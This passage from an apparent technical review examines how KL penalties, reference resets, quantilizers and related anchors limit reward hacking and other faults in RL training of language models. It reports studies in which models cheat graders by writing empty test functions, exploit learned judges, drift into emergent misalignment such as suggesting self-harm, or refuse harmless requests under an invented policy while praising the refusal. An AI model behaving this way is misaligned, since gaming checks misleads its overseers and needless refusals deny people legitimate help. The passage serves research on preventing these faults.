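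The mathematical argument links a small gradient to an accurate reward model. Training with this term favors maxima where small changes in the weights barely affect the reward. At such a maximum, the agent rarely produces two similar answers with very different scores. If the true reward changes smoothly, the reward model has misjudged such pairs, so fewer of them mean fewer errors. The proof assumes that actions are points in a continuous space and that the policy adds Gaussian noise to them, but neither assumption holds for text. It also can't rule out a broad plateau where the reward model is wrong.

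The researchers estimate the extra term by moving the weights slightly along the gradient and recomputing the gradient on the same answers. In one math experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

Resets seem to have a similar effect without the extra term. The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They reset the reference policy every 200 steps. In each phase, the gradient spiked, then shrank once the reward leveled off. The training reward model's errors on the agent's summaries shrank along with the gradient, so the next phase started where the reward model was more accurate.

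Performance varied by task. The table shows how often a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. The judge was the gold reward model for summaries and GPT-4.1 Nano for general instructions.

| Task and model | Fixed penalty | Penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
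| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets gave large gains on three of the four summarization models but did no better than a fixed penalty on general instructions. When the researchers repeated the 1.5B instruction experiment with new reward models, resets lost to the fixed penalty 22.3% to 25.1% in one repeat and won 42.4% to 38.5% in the other, which used the most accurate of the three reward models. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they give little reason to rely on resets when the reward model is inaccurate.

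The most informative comparison is with a schedule that keeps the original reference and lowers the penalty weight to β/i in phase i. If every phase converges, this schedule and the resets lead to the same sequence of ideal policies, but resets did better on the summarization task with Pythia 1B. So the penalty's growing share of the loss can't fully explain the benefit of resets, because lowering β should have fixed that too.

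Coverage collapse doesn't explain this result well either. If the fixed reference had stalled training, the agent should have scored lower on the reward model it was training on. But after 1,200 steps, a run with a fixed reference at β = 0.06 and a run with resets at β = 0.3 scored about the same on that model, and the run with resets scored much higher on the gold reward model. The researchers attribute the difference to the penalty, which after each reset keeps the agent near the region it has just found, where the reward model is accurate. A weaker penalty toward the original model wouldn't keep it there.

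They also found that longer phases generally gave better results for the same total number of steps, though 400-step phases took too much compute for regular use. The gradient shrinks mainly after the reward levels off, so a developer who resets at the first sign of a plateau, as NVIDIA did, could miss much of this benefit.

Gradient regularization on its own did better than either kind of penalty on the instruction task, reaching 59.2% with the 3B model. It also did better when a small language model marked grade-school math answers. Without regularization, a 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, but it reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. The researchers hadn't tuned β for the math task, so a better-tuned penalty might narrow the gap.

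### Making the agent its own demonstrator

A developer can also replace the demonstrations behind the reference. In *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations*, Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024) did this for control tasks, including holding a simulated fixed-wing aircraft at a chosen angle and speed. Their demonstrations for the aircraft task came mostly from a simple automatic controller that often flew inefficiently.

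Each round starts by training a clone on the current demonstrations. The agent then practices with a KL penalty for diverging from that clone. The researchers record the improved agent and use its recordings to extend the demonstrations and replace worse ones. The next round trains a new clone on the updated demonstrations.

On the aircraft task, the first clone succeeded 17% of the time. Practice raised this to 38% with a fixed penalty, 30% with an annealed one, and 32% with a reference that gradually followed the agent. After the second round of the iterative method, the agent succeeded 54% of the time. With a well-chosen β, it reached 72% by the fourth round.

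As the demonstrations improved, a stronger anchor became more useful. In the first round, β = 0.001 worked best, with 38% success, while β = 0.1 gave 22%. In every later round, β = 0.1 was best. In the fourth, it gave 72%, compared with 66% at β = 0.001 and 56% with no penalty. A developer who had removed the anchor after the first round would have missed this later benefit.

Gong and colleagues also tested a version that works like an ordinary reference reset, keeping the trained agent as both the new starting point and the new reference. It did worse than training a new clone on the updated demonstrations. They attribute this to *primacy bias*, the tendency of a network to stay overfitted to its earliest experience. A new clone doesn't inherit that overfitting, though it may start out weaker than the agent whose recordings it learned from. ProRL's practice of clearing the optimizer state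 discards much less, because it keeps the network's weights.

The method also worked when people gave the first demonstrations, though less well. Starting from 613 recordings of human play, the agent reached 29% success in the first round and 36% in the second. By then the set had grown to 21,014 recordings, at most 3% of them from people. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the new data may not match human demonstrations.

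### A limit on speed, not distance

After several resets, the anchor still limits how quickly the agent changes, but not how far it ends up from human behavior. In the Go example, the agent finishes 5.7 nats from the human model, but its training log would show no phase with a divergence above about 0.12 nats. The divergences from all ten phases sum to only 0.36 nats, so a developer can't find the total distance by adding them up.

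Resetting the reference can also hide a warning sign of reward hacking. NVIDIA sometimes reset the reference after the divergence had spiked. The reset returns the measured divergence to zero whether the spike came from useful learning or the start of reward hacking.

The developer needs a frozen copy of the original reference to track the real distance. At regular intervals, the current agent answers a fixed set of questions, and the developer estimates its divergence from the frozen copy by comparing the log-probabilities that the two models assign to those answers. This needs no extra training and can run on saved checkpoints. Because this is a reverse divergence, it barely reflects behavior that the agent has dropped, so the developer should also have the original model write some answers and check whether the agent still gives them a reasonable probability.

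A large distance from the original model doesn't prove harm. In the summarization experiments, the researchers plotted the gold score against this distance, measured as divergence, and resets did better than every fixed β they tried. The agent evidently made better use of its freedom to move away from the original model, at least for the quality that the gold model measured. The summaries may still have lost some human quality that the gold model ignores.

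If the distance itself has to stay limited, the developer can add a second penalty toward the original reference, with its own weight β₀, and never reset that one. The ideal policy then still moves a little further with each reset, but it settles at

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp( r(a)/β₀ ),

which is where a single run at β₀ would end. The moving reference controls the speed and the fixed one sets the limit. The cost is a second frozen model to run during training.

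A moving reference may be enough when the anchor is there to supply skill or stability, because the agent's own recent behavior can provide both. But it can't preserve human conventions. If the agent has drifted from them, each reset makes the drifted conventions part of the new reference, and further training then keeps the agent close to those. A Diplomacy player or a self-driving car therefore needs a reference that still represents the people it will meet.

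## How much protection an anchor gives against a faulty reward

A fixed human reference may also limit the damage from a faulty reward. An accountant could raise a company's reported profit by deleting its debts from the books, but accountants rarely do this. An agent that stays close to what accountants do should rarely do it either, even if its reward counts only reported profit. Its designers don't have to anticipate the trick, because human behavior already mostly excludes it.

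The simplest anchored agent only copies people. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The copycat wouldn't plot to take over the world unless its user would, but it also can't do much better than the people it copies. It is harder to keep some of this safety in an agent that departs from human behavior to earn more reward and keeps getting better at earning it.

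### Choosing at random from the best human actions

Jessica Taylor designed an agent for this purpose, called the *quantilizer*, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks actions by expected reward and chooses at random from the top fraction q of the human distribution. Suppose people choose equally often among 10,000 actions, and q is 1/100. The quantilizer then picks at random from the 100 actions with the highest expected reward, so it takes each of them once in 100 times, compared with once in 10,000 for people.

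Because the quantilizer only drops actions and scales up the rest, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is among people:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q,

where D is the human distribution and Q is the quantilizer's. Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the reward leaves out, and suppose that c(a) is never negative. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) · c(a) / q,

which is 1/q times the harm to expect from a person. With q = 1/10,000, a disaster that people cause once in a million times has at most a 1% chance. The proof doesn't mention the reward, so the bound holds however wrong the reward is and however good the agent is at maximizing it.

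No other method has a better guarantee of this kind, as Carey (2019) explains in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restating Taylor's results. If an agent is more than 1/q times as likely as people are to take some action, all the hidden harm might lie in that action. Among agents that stay within this limit, the quantilizer has the highest expected reward.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. An answer can be chosen only if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its original probability. Picking the best of 10,000 human-like answers therefore limits the chance of the one-in-a-million disaster to at most 1%. The forum discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests best-of-n sampling as a simple way to approximate a quantilizer with language models.

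The bound assumes that the reward leaves out only harm. A nurse who fills in forms at the bedside may notice that a patient is getting worse, and a quantilizer that keeps only the fastest ways of filling in forms could lose that benefit. Carey shows that if the hidden effects of actions can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that this applies to a fully general, autonomous agent, because its actions could have complex effects far into the future.

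The bound also covers only one choice. A quantilizer that chooses separately each day with q = 0.1 can make a particular four-day sequence 10,000 times as likely as it is among people. To keep the guarantee, the quantilizer has to choose among whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for sequences of decisions in environments with finitely many situations, assuming that costs are independent.

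Carey tested quantilizers on three games with recorded human play and a deliberately faulty reward. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward instead of for moving forward. In all three games, agents trained only on the reward exploited it and did worse than the quantilizers. But only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 in the one-legged robot game, clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two games, including the only one to which the guarantee applied, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey could only approximate a quantilizer, by training a clone on the highest-scoring recordings, and the clone's errors may have outweighed the benefit of choosing better recordings.

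### What the same budget allows under a KL limit

A quantilizer with q = 1/10,000 diverges from human behavior by at most ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats. A KL budget of 9.2 nats might therefore seem equally safe, but it is far weaker. Suppose that a faulty reward favors a disaster that people cause with probability h. The agent raises this probability to x and keeps everything else in its original proportions, which is the way to reach x with the least divergence. The divergence is then

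x · ln(x/h) + (1 − x) · ln( (1 − x)/(1 − h) ).

With h at one in a million and x at 0.71, the first term is 9.57 and the second is −0.36, for a total of 9.21. The budget therefore allows about a 71% chance of the disaster, compared with 1% for the quantilizer.

The agent is 710,000 times as likely as a person to cause the disaster, but KL divergence averages only the logarithm of that ratio, about 13.5, with the small negative values for everything else. A quantilizer limits the ratio itself for each action, so ordinary behavior elsewhere can't offset an extreme action.

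Other measures fall between these two. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio instead of its logarithm:

χ²(P‖D) = Σ P(a) · P(a)/D(a) − 1.

*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a single family of measures, each with an order α, that runs from KL to the quantilizer's limit. KL has order 1, chi-squared corresponds to order 2, and the measures approach the quantilizer's limit as α goes to infinity.

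The table compares three limits, each just loose enough for an agent to always take an action that people take once in 10,000 times.

| Limit on the agent | Highest chance of a one-in-a-million disaster | Highest chance of a one-in-a-billion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 9.2 nats | 71% | 48% |
| Chi-squared of 9,999 | 10% | 0.3% |
| Probability ratio of 10,000 | 1% | 0.001% |

Under a KL budget, how rarely people cause the disaster makes little difference to how likely the agent can be to cause it. If people cause it one time in a million, keeping the agent's probability to 1% would require a budget of about 0.08 nats.

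These are worst cases, which an agent reaches only if the faulty reward is higher for the disaster than for anything else it could do with the budget. But a fixed penalty weight has the same weakness. An agent has even odds of taking a one-in-a-million action when the reward for that action is 13.8β higher than for the alternatives, compared with 9.2β for the one-in-10,000 move in Go. An error in the reward therefore has to be only 1.5 times as large as the Go move's real advantage to make the disaster as likely as that move.

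### When the reference only predicts people

These bounds compare the agent with its reference, which in practice is a model of human behavior. If people cause a disaster one time in a million but the model gives it a probability of one in 10,000, the quantilizer's limit on the chance of disaster rises from 1% to 100%.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even an ideal predictor makes such errors, and that a capable agent will find them. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor is uncertain what people would do, so it has to assign some probability to actions they would never take. A reward-seeking agent can then choose whichever of these actions scores highest. Strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward also tend to be simple to describe, and a good predictor is especially slow to rule out simple behavior.

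Their proof uses a predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the human recordings. Each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's initial weight. Take any explanation, and take an event E that has never happened. Another program makes the same predictions until E, and from then on predicts that people will pursue the maximum reward. The recordings fit both programs equally well. If the change takes Δ extra bits, the predictor must give at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of its total weight to such programs. An agent that waits for E and then pursues the reward therefore has a total divergence of at most

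Δ · ln(2) nats.

A change that takes 30 extra bits to describe comes to 21 nats, whether the agent then acts for an hour or for ten years. The extra bits have to describe the event, the reward, a search for good plans and a number that sets how much reward to aim for. The reward takes very few bits to describe if it is just a running total that the agent receives.

Recording more human behavior barely improves the protection. As recordings accumulate, fewer simple events remain that have never occurred, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

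The training loss can also be low when the clone allows actions that people never take. If the clone gives such an action a 1% chance, its error is only 0.01 nats in the direction that training measures. An agent that matches the clone exactly also takes the action 1% of the time, so its divergence from people is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way. They had Mixtral, an open language model, write conversations between a teacher and a student. They then trained an agent to write the teacher's lines and rewarded it when another model scored the student's replies as positive. Mixtral was also the reference, and the agent's total divergence from it over a 256-token conversation couldn't exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

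With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model rated each empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted silence too, so continuing it added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent could establish the pattern only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations and preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

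With a 10-nat budget, an agent can routinely do something that the reference does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in the training text behave this way even that often. Lengthening the conversations while keeping the same total budget lowered the average divergence per token, but the silences did not become less frequent, and with 20 nats they became more frequent. An agent's behavior can therefore change completely even when its divergence per token is low.

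The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral isn't an ideal predictor, and the agent's strategy was simple because silence is simple, which doesn't show that reward-maximizing strategies are simple in general. The result was also harmless. But the experiment does show an agent using a small budget to switch its reference into an odd pattern, the step the proof depends on.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of predictor, which keeps every explanation of human behavior that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an odd action probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0, this *pessimistic* predictor gives it 0. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. As long as the true explanation is among those kept, the predictor never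 gives an action a higher probability than a person would, so the agent can't diverge from people more than it diverges from the predictor.

This corrects the reference, but KL is still an average. An action that people never take now has a probability of zero, but with a budget of 9.2 nats the agent could still cause the one-in-a-million disaster 71% of the time. A quantilizer that used the pessimistic predictor would avoid both problems, because limiting the ratio to the predictor's probability also limits the ratio to the human probability.

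Nobody yet knows how to compute such a predictor efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. Several separately trained networks might approximate it, but the researchers are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every plausible explanation. The agent would also need people available to answer its questions, though in theory it would ask less and less often. Even if all this worked, the researchers expect only "decently-superhuman performance".

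Their argument is about agents that seek reward, and two of them, Cohen and Hutter, consider imitation alone much safer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they examine and reject six published arguments that an advanced imitator of people could cause human extinction.

### Optimizing a learned reward too hard

For ordinary chatbot training, there are measurements of how much protection staying close provides. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized language models against the smaller ones. As a language model moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

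best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·ln d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. On the best-of-n curve, the whole gain is gone at four times the divergence of the peak. On the reinforcement-learning curve, that happens at about 7.4 times the peak.

A KL penalty didn't raise the peak gold score. The score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In later work, resetting the reference model did better on a similar summarization task, which suggests that the score can also depend on the path the model takes.

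More capable agents didn't exploit the reward model more in this experiment. Agents with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between the measured score and the gold score. This is only mildly reassuring because both are tiny by current standards. Better reward models helped more. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and beyond that, more data raised the gold score.

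The same curve appears when developers train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the budget should depend on the amount of data. They found that the real gain grows roughly as

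√( min( ln M, K ) ),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL budget. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. A budget well above ln M adds nothing and risks over-optimization. With 10,000 comparisons, ln M is 9.2 nats. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain would take four times the budget and 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, comparisons. Collecting more human judgments therefore does little to make a large departure from the reference safe.

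Another approach is to make the reward itself more cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to avoid overrating answers. A KL penalty helped a great deal with the ordinary reward model, but models trained with the pessimistic one did better without the penalty.

### Rare errors and unfamiliar situations

Gao's curves describe typical errors in a reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rare, extreme errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper splits the measured reward into real usefulness plus an error, and examines how often the error is very large.

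Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in a million by 1,000 points. An agent that gives such answers 1% of the time gains about 10 points on average and diverges from the reference by 0.08 nats. Suppose the reward model also overrates one answer in a trillion by a million points. An agent that gives those answers once in 100,000 times gains the same 10 points with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that larger errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, the measured reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks toward zero and the agent is no more useful than the reference.

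If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to real usefulness, lowering β makes the agent more useful. Kwa and colleagues found that two open reward models looked light-tailed, although the results for one were ambiguous on random text. They also searched for answers with extreme scores, and found that using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. But they think real errors are probably related to usefulness, in which case lowering β may not make the agent more useful. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as a mark from 0 to 1, rules out the failure caused by heavy-tailed errors.

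Chi-squared divergence is much harder to exploit in this way. It is about 100 for both agents in the example, so making the error rarer and larger doesn't help the agent. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related result for the family of measures that runs from KL to the quantilizer's limit. For any measure in the family with order above 1, a fixed budget limits how much a class of heavy-tailed errors can raise the measured reward, though that class excludes the most extreme tails.

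Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan add in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that a penalty on actions may miss the situations those actions lead to. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks much like the reference policy but leaves the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalize the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions of situations and actions over time, which they estimate with a separate network.

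They assume that the measured and true rewards have a correlation of r under the reference policy. If g is the agent's gain in measured reward, in standard deviations, they prove that its true reward also improves whenever

g > √( (1 − r²) · χ² ).

The experiments tested several kinds of penalty in five simulated environments, each with a faulty reward. In the traffic task, the measured reward was average speed, and cars trained without a penalty blocked the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely. The table shows the true reward in four of the environments, where higher is better.

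| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Either penalty prevented the collapse, but in the pandemic and diabetes tasks the KL penalty gave almost no improvement over the reference. In the fifth environment, a chatbot, the two kinds of penalty did about equally well. Each figure is for the penalty weight that gave the best true reward. A developer who sees only the measured reward couldn't choose that weight as reliably.

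In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee weak in the worst case. They train the agent against the worst reward that has the same correlation, and report better worst-case results in every environment they tried. However, their formula guarantees an improvement under the same condition on g. Suppose r is 0.9 and the agent always takes an action that the reference takes once in 10,000 times, so χ² is 9,999. Both results then guarantee an improvement only if the measured reward rises by more than 44 standard deviations.

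### The case against mimicry

Christiano objects to the copycat because people and machines can do different things. Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them but can knock them over just as the person does. By most definitions, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. Always failing has a divergence of 3 nats from the person's behavior. The designers want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but doing so has an infinite divergence because the person never does it.

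*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a person does. Even if this AI imitates people as well as it can, the imitation will seldom produce a solution. A quantilizer with a tight limit on how much more likely it can make any output than the imitation does will therefore seldom produce one either. A KL penalty leaves more room to solve the puzzle, but does little to ensure that the AI solves it as a person would.

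Designers could instead anchor the outcome, by comparing how often the robot and a person end up with the blocks stacked. The robot could then work at its own speed, but the anchor would no longer restrict its methods, which are the source of much of the danger from a faulty reward. Christiano suggests having an AI imitate a person who already has an AI's help, which would give it a wider range of behavior to copy. He concludes that imitation gives no real guarantee that an agent "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that designers shouldn't want one. He considers it sensible to fall back on maximization, but still thinks it's worth trying to fix direct imitation.

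One reply is that a weak guarantee is better than none. A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that if developers have a policy they know to be safe, and know nothing about the hidden costs of departing from it except that they are never negative, they might as well use something like a quantilizer. Christiano's example doesn't refute this, because his robot, though useless, does no more damage than a person who knocks over blocks. The reply is weaker when the reference is a learned model, because developers may rely on a bound that doesn't hold for real people.

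### The price of a tight guarantee

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines an agent that pursues a fixed goal defined by outcomes, such as curing cancer. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same researchers, interprets catastrophe as the agent undoing benefits that past human activity has produced. In the researchers' model, simple or random behavior is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount makes the results both safe and valuable.

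An anchor is one way to set such a limit, but the quantilizer's bound shows how little room there may be. Suppose people take a useful action with probability p and cause a disaster with probability h. To take the useful action every time, the agent needs a q of p or less, and the bound on the disaster is then at best

h / p.

If h is one in a million and people take the useful action half the time, the chance of disaster is at most two in a million. If they take the useful action once in 10,000 times, the limit is 1%, and if they take it once in a million times, there is no protection. The guarantee therefore tends to weaken as the agent improves and relies more on rare actions.

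A developer could instead start by setting a limit on the risk. To keep the chance of the same disaster to one in 10,000, q must be at least 1/100. The agent could then take the action that people take one time in 10,000 at most 1% of the time, and would lose at least 99% of what it could gain by always taking it. With a perfect model of people, the agent would never cause a disaster that no person would ever cause, because the model would give that disaster a probability of zero. For the same reason, the agent could never try a cancer treatment that no person would ever think of.

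## What is lost in practice, and what can replace it

A guarantee describes the worst case, but a developer who plans to weaken an anchor also wants to know what usually goes wrong. Researchers have measured this for several properties of language models, and have tested substitutes that protect one property without holding the whole model near its reference. (For compatibility with human partners, a reference built from those people is still the best-tested protection.)

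### Cheating on the reward

A KL penalty can stop cheating completely. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems with a grader that the model could fool. The grader gave full reward if the model wrote its own test function and the function ran without an error, even if it tested nothing. The researchers counted an answer as cheating if it contained such a function and its solution failed real tests.

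Training used one system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. The table averages results over that prompt and three others.

| Training | Correct solutions | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| With a KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 40.3% | 0% |
| With the penalty only under the default prompt | 44.2% | under 0.1% |

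Without a penalty, the model cheated 54% of the time even under a prompt that forbade it. The ordinary penalty prevented this but preserved less than a fifth of the improvement in accuracy. The accuracy figures have margins of error of up to six points, so the exact loss is uncertain.

The last row shows Zhao and colleagues' substitute, which applies the penalty only to answers the model gives without a system prompt. The model remains free to change under the training prompt, but cheating stayed near zero even with that prompt. They suggest that reinforcement learning can only strengthen cheating that the model tries, and that preserving its default behavior made it less likely to try. The method requires generating a second set of answers during training. This test covered only one small model and one way of cheating.

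A KL penalty did not stop a model from exploiting a learned judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to get high scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge that rated answers from 0 to 9. The judge had been trained to reproduce the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which served as the measure of true quality. The model exploited the judge in much the same way at every penalty weight (β) tested: 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. With no penalty, larger judges delayed the problem but didn't prevent it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) also found that a KL penalty made only a marginal difference when models searched for loopholes in simulated rule systems.

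One likely reason for the contrast is that the programming task had a single obvious trick, which the untrained model never used. A judge may have many small weaknesses, and a model can exploit some of them with fairly ordinary wording, which adds little divergence. The programming result also doesn't rule out that the model would have found the trick in a longer run.

A KL penalty gives less protection if the reference already cheats. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested eight off-the-shelf models on a task with a flawed reward, and only two learned to exploit it. After fine-tuning on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed cheating, most models learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. If a reference cheats 1% of the time, cheating every time adds only 4.6 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.01, the penalty for this is 0.046,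 compared with a full reward of 1.

The penalty can even lead to more cheating than training without it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that a penalty holds the model to its original mix of honest and dishonest answers among those the grader accepts. In one small experiment, training without a penalty had made cheating rarer. Raising β to 0.3 undid this and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

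Replacing the human anchor with a better judge can mislead, as Liu and colleagues' results show. They trained judges to reason before scoring, using gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning as examples. Models trained against these judges also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b. The researchers found that in more than 100 examples, one such model consistently refused harmless requests, cited an invented policy that forbade them, and praised its own refusal. The same model beat its baseline about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

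*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) adds penalties as training goes on. A language model periodically reads the training answers, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor, and writes a penalty for each. A judge then applies these penalties to every answer. In clinical counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks, while the added penalties allowed longer training and better results. The developer has to pay for a judge to read every answer, and the method can only penalize a habit after it appears.

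DeepSeek limited how long its model could exploit a learned reward. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes a test in which the score from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on programming-contest problems fell. The developers therefore used preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. This limit gives up whatever longer training on those rewards might have added. Gradient regularization is another option that needs no reference model.

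### Harmful behavior that spreads

Fine-tuning on bad examples in a narrow field can make a model behave badly in general. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may suggest self-harm in answer to an everyday question. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested a KL penalty toward the original, safe model as a defense. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on four sets of 5,400 subtly harmful answers, one each on code, law, medicine and security. They asked each model 24 general questions many times and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers.

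They also trained models on algebra with swapped operators, where a plus sign might mean multiplication, to see how much the defenses hindered learning.

| Defense | Harmful answers to general questions | Incoherent answers | Accuracy with swapped operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 34% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| "Evil" vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 35% |
| Selected safe examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36% |

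The first two columns show averages over the four harmful datasets, and the last shows averages over three difficulty levels. Each figure in these averages comes from a single run.

The penalty removed more than 90% of the harmful answers, but the model didn't learn the new algebra at all. It also learned less from the harmful datasets, with harmful answers within the training field falling from 36% to 19%. This shows that the penalty limits whatever the model would learn from the data, whether useful or harmful.

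The penalty hurt performance much less on other tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. In reinforcement learning on grade-school math, a smaller model rose from 66% to 88% with the penalty and to 91% without it.

Before training, the model scored close to zero on both the Faroese questions and the swapped operators, so the starting score didn't predict where the penalty would hurt. The model's confidence probably did predict this. It strongly predicted ordinary addition for a plus sign, so it gave the right answer under the new rules almost no probability. The Faroese answers were passages copied from a text, and the model may have given them a much higher probability.

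Kaczér and colleagues' preferred substitute adds 5% more training data, chosen from ordinary, harmless conversations. They scored each candidate example by

(L_misaligned − L_safe) / (L_safe + ε),

where each L is a model's average loss per token on the example's answer, and ε keeps very small denominators from distorting the ranking. A high score means that a misaligned model finds a good answer much less likely than a safe model does. They removed refusals from the selection because these led to more incoherent answers. The method didn't slow learning, but the model gave incoherent answers about ten times as often as with the KL penalty.

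This substitute requires the developer to train some misaligned models first, so the developer must know roughly what the failure looks like. The models don't have to match that failure exactly, since the researchers always used misaligned models from fields other than the one they were defending against.

The "evil" vector is an internal activation pattern that the researchers associate with evil behavior. They added it during training to reduce how much the weights shifted toward the trait. This worked well in fine-tuning, but in the math experiment it kept the model at 66%, or lowered it to 38% at a higher strength.

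Zhao and colleagues' default-prompt penalty also limits how much a trained behavior spreads to other prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples of cheating under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Without the penalty, the model also cheated about 70% of the time under other prompts. With the penalty, the rate fell to 11% under other prompts but stayed above 70% under the training prompt. Mixing in the original model's own answers worked about as well.

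Kaczér and colleagues cite research showing that misalignment can spread after only a little further training without the penalty, so a defense may have to stay on. A developer who anneals β to zero should therefore test for misalignment again soon afterward.

### Readable reasoning

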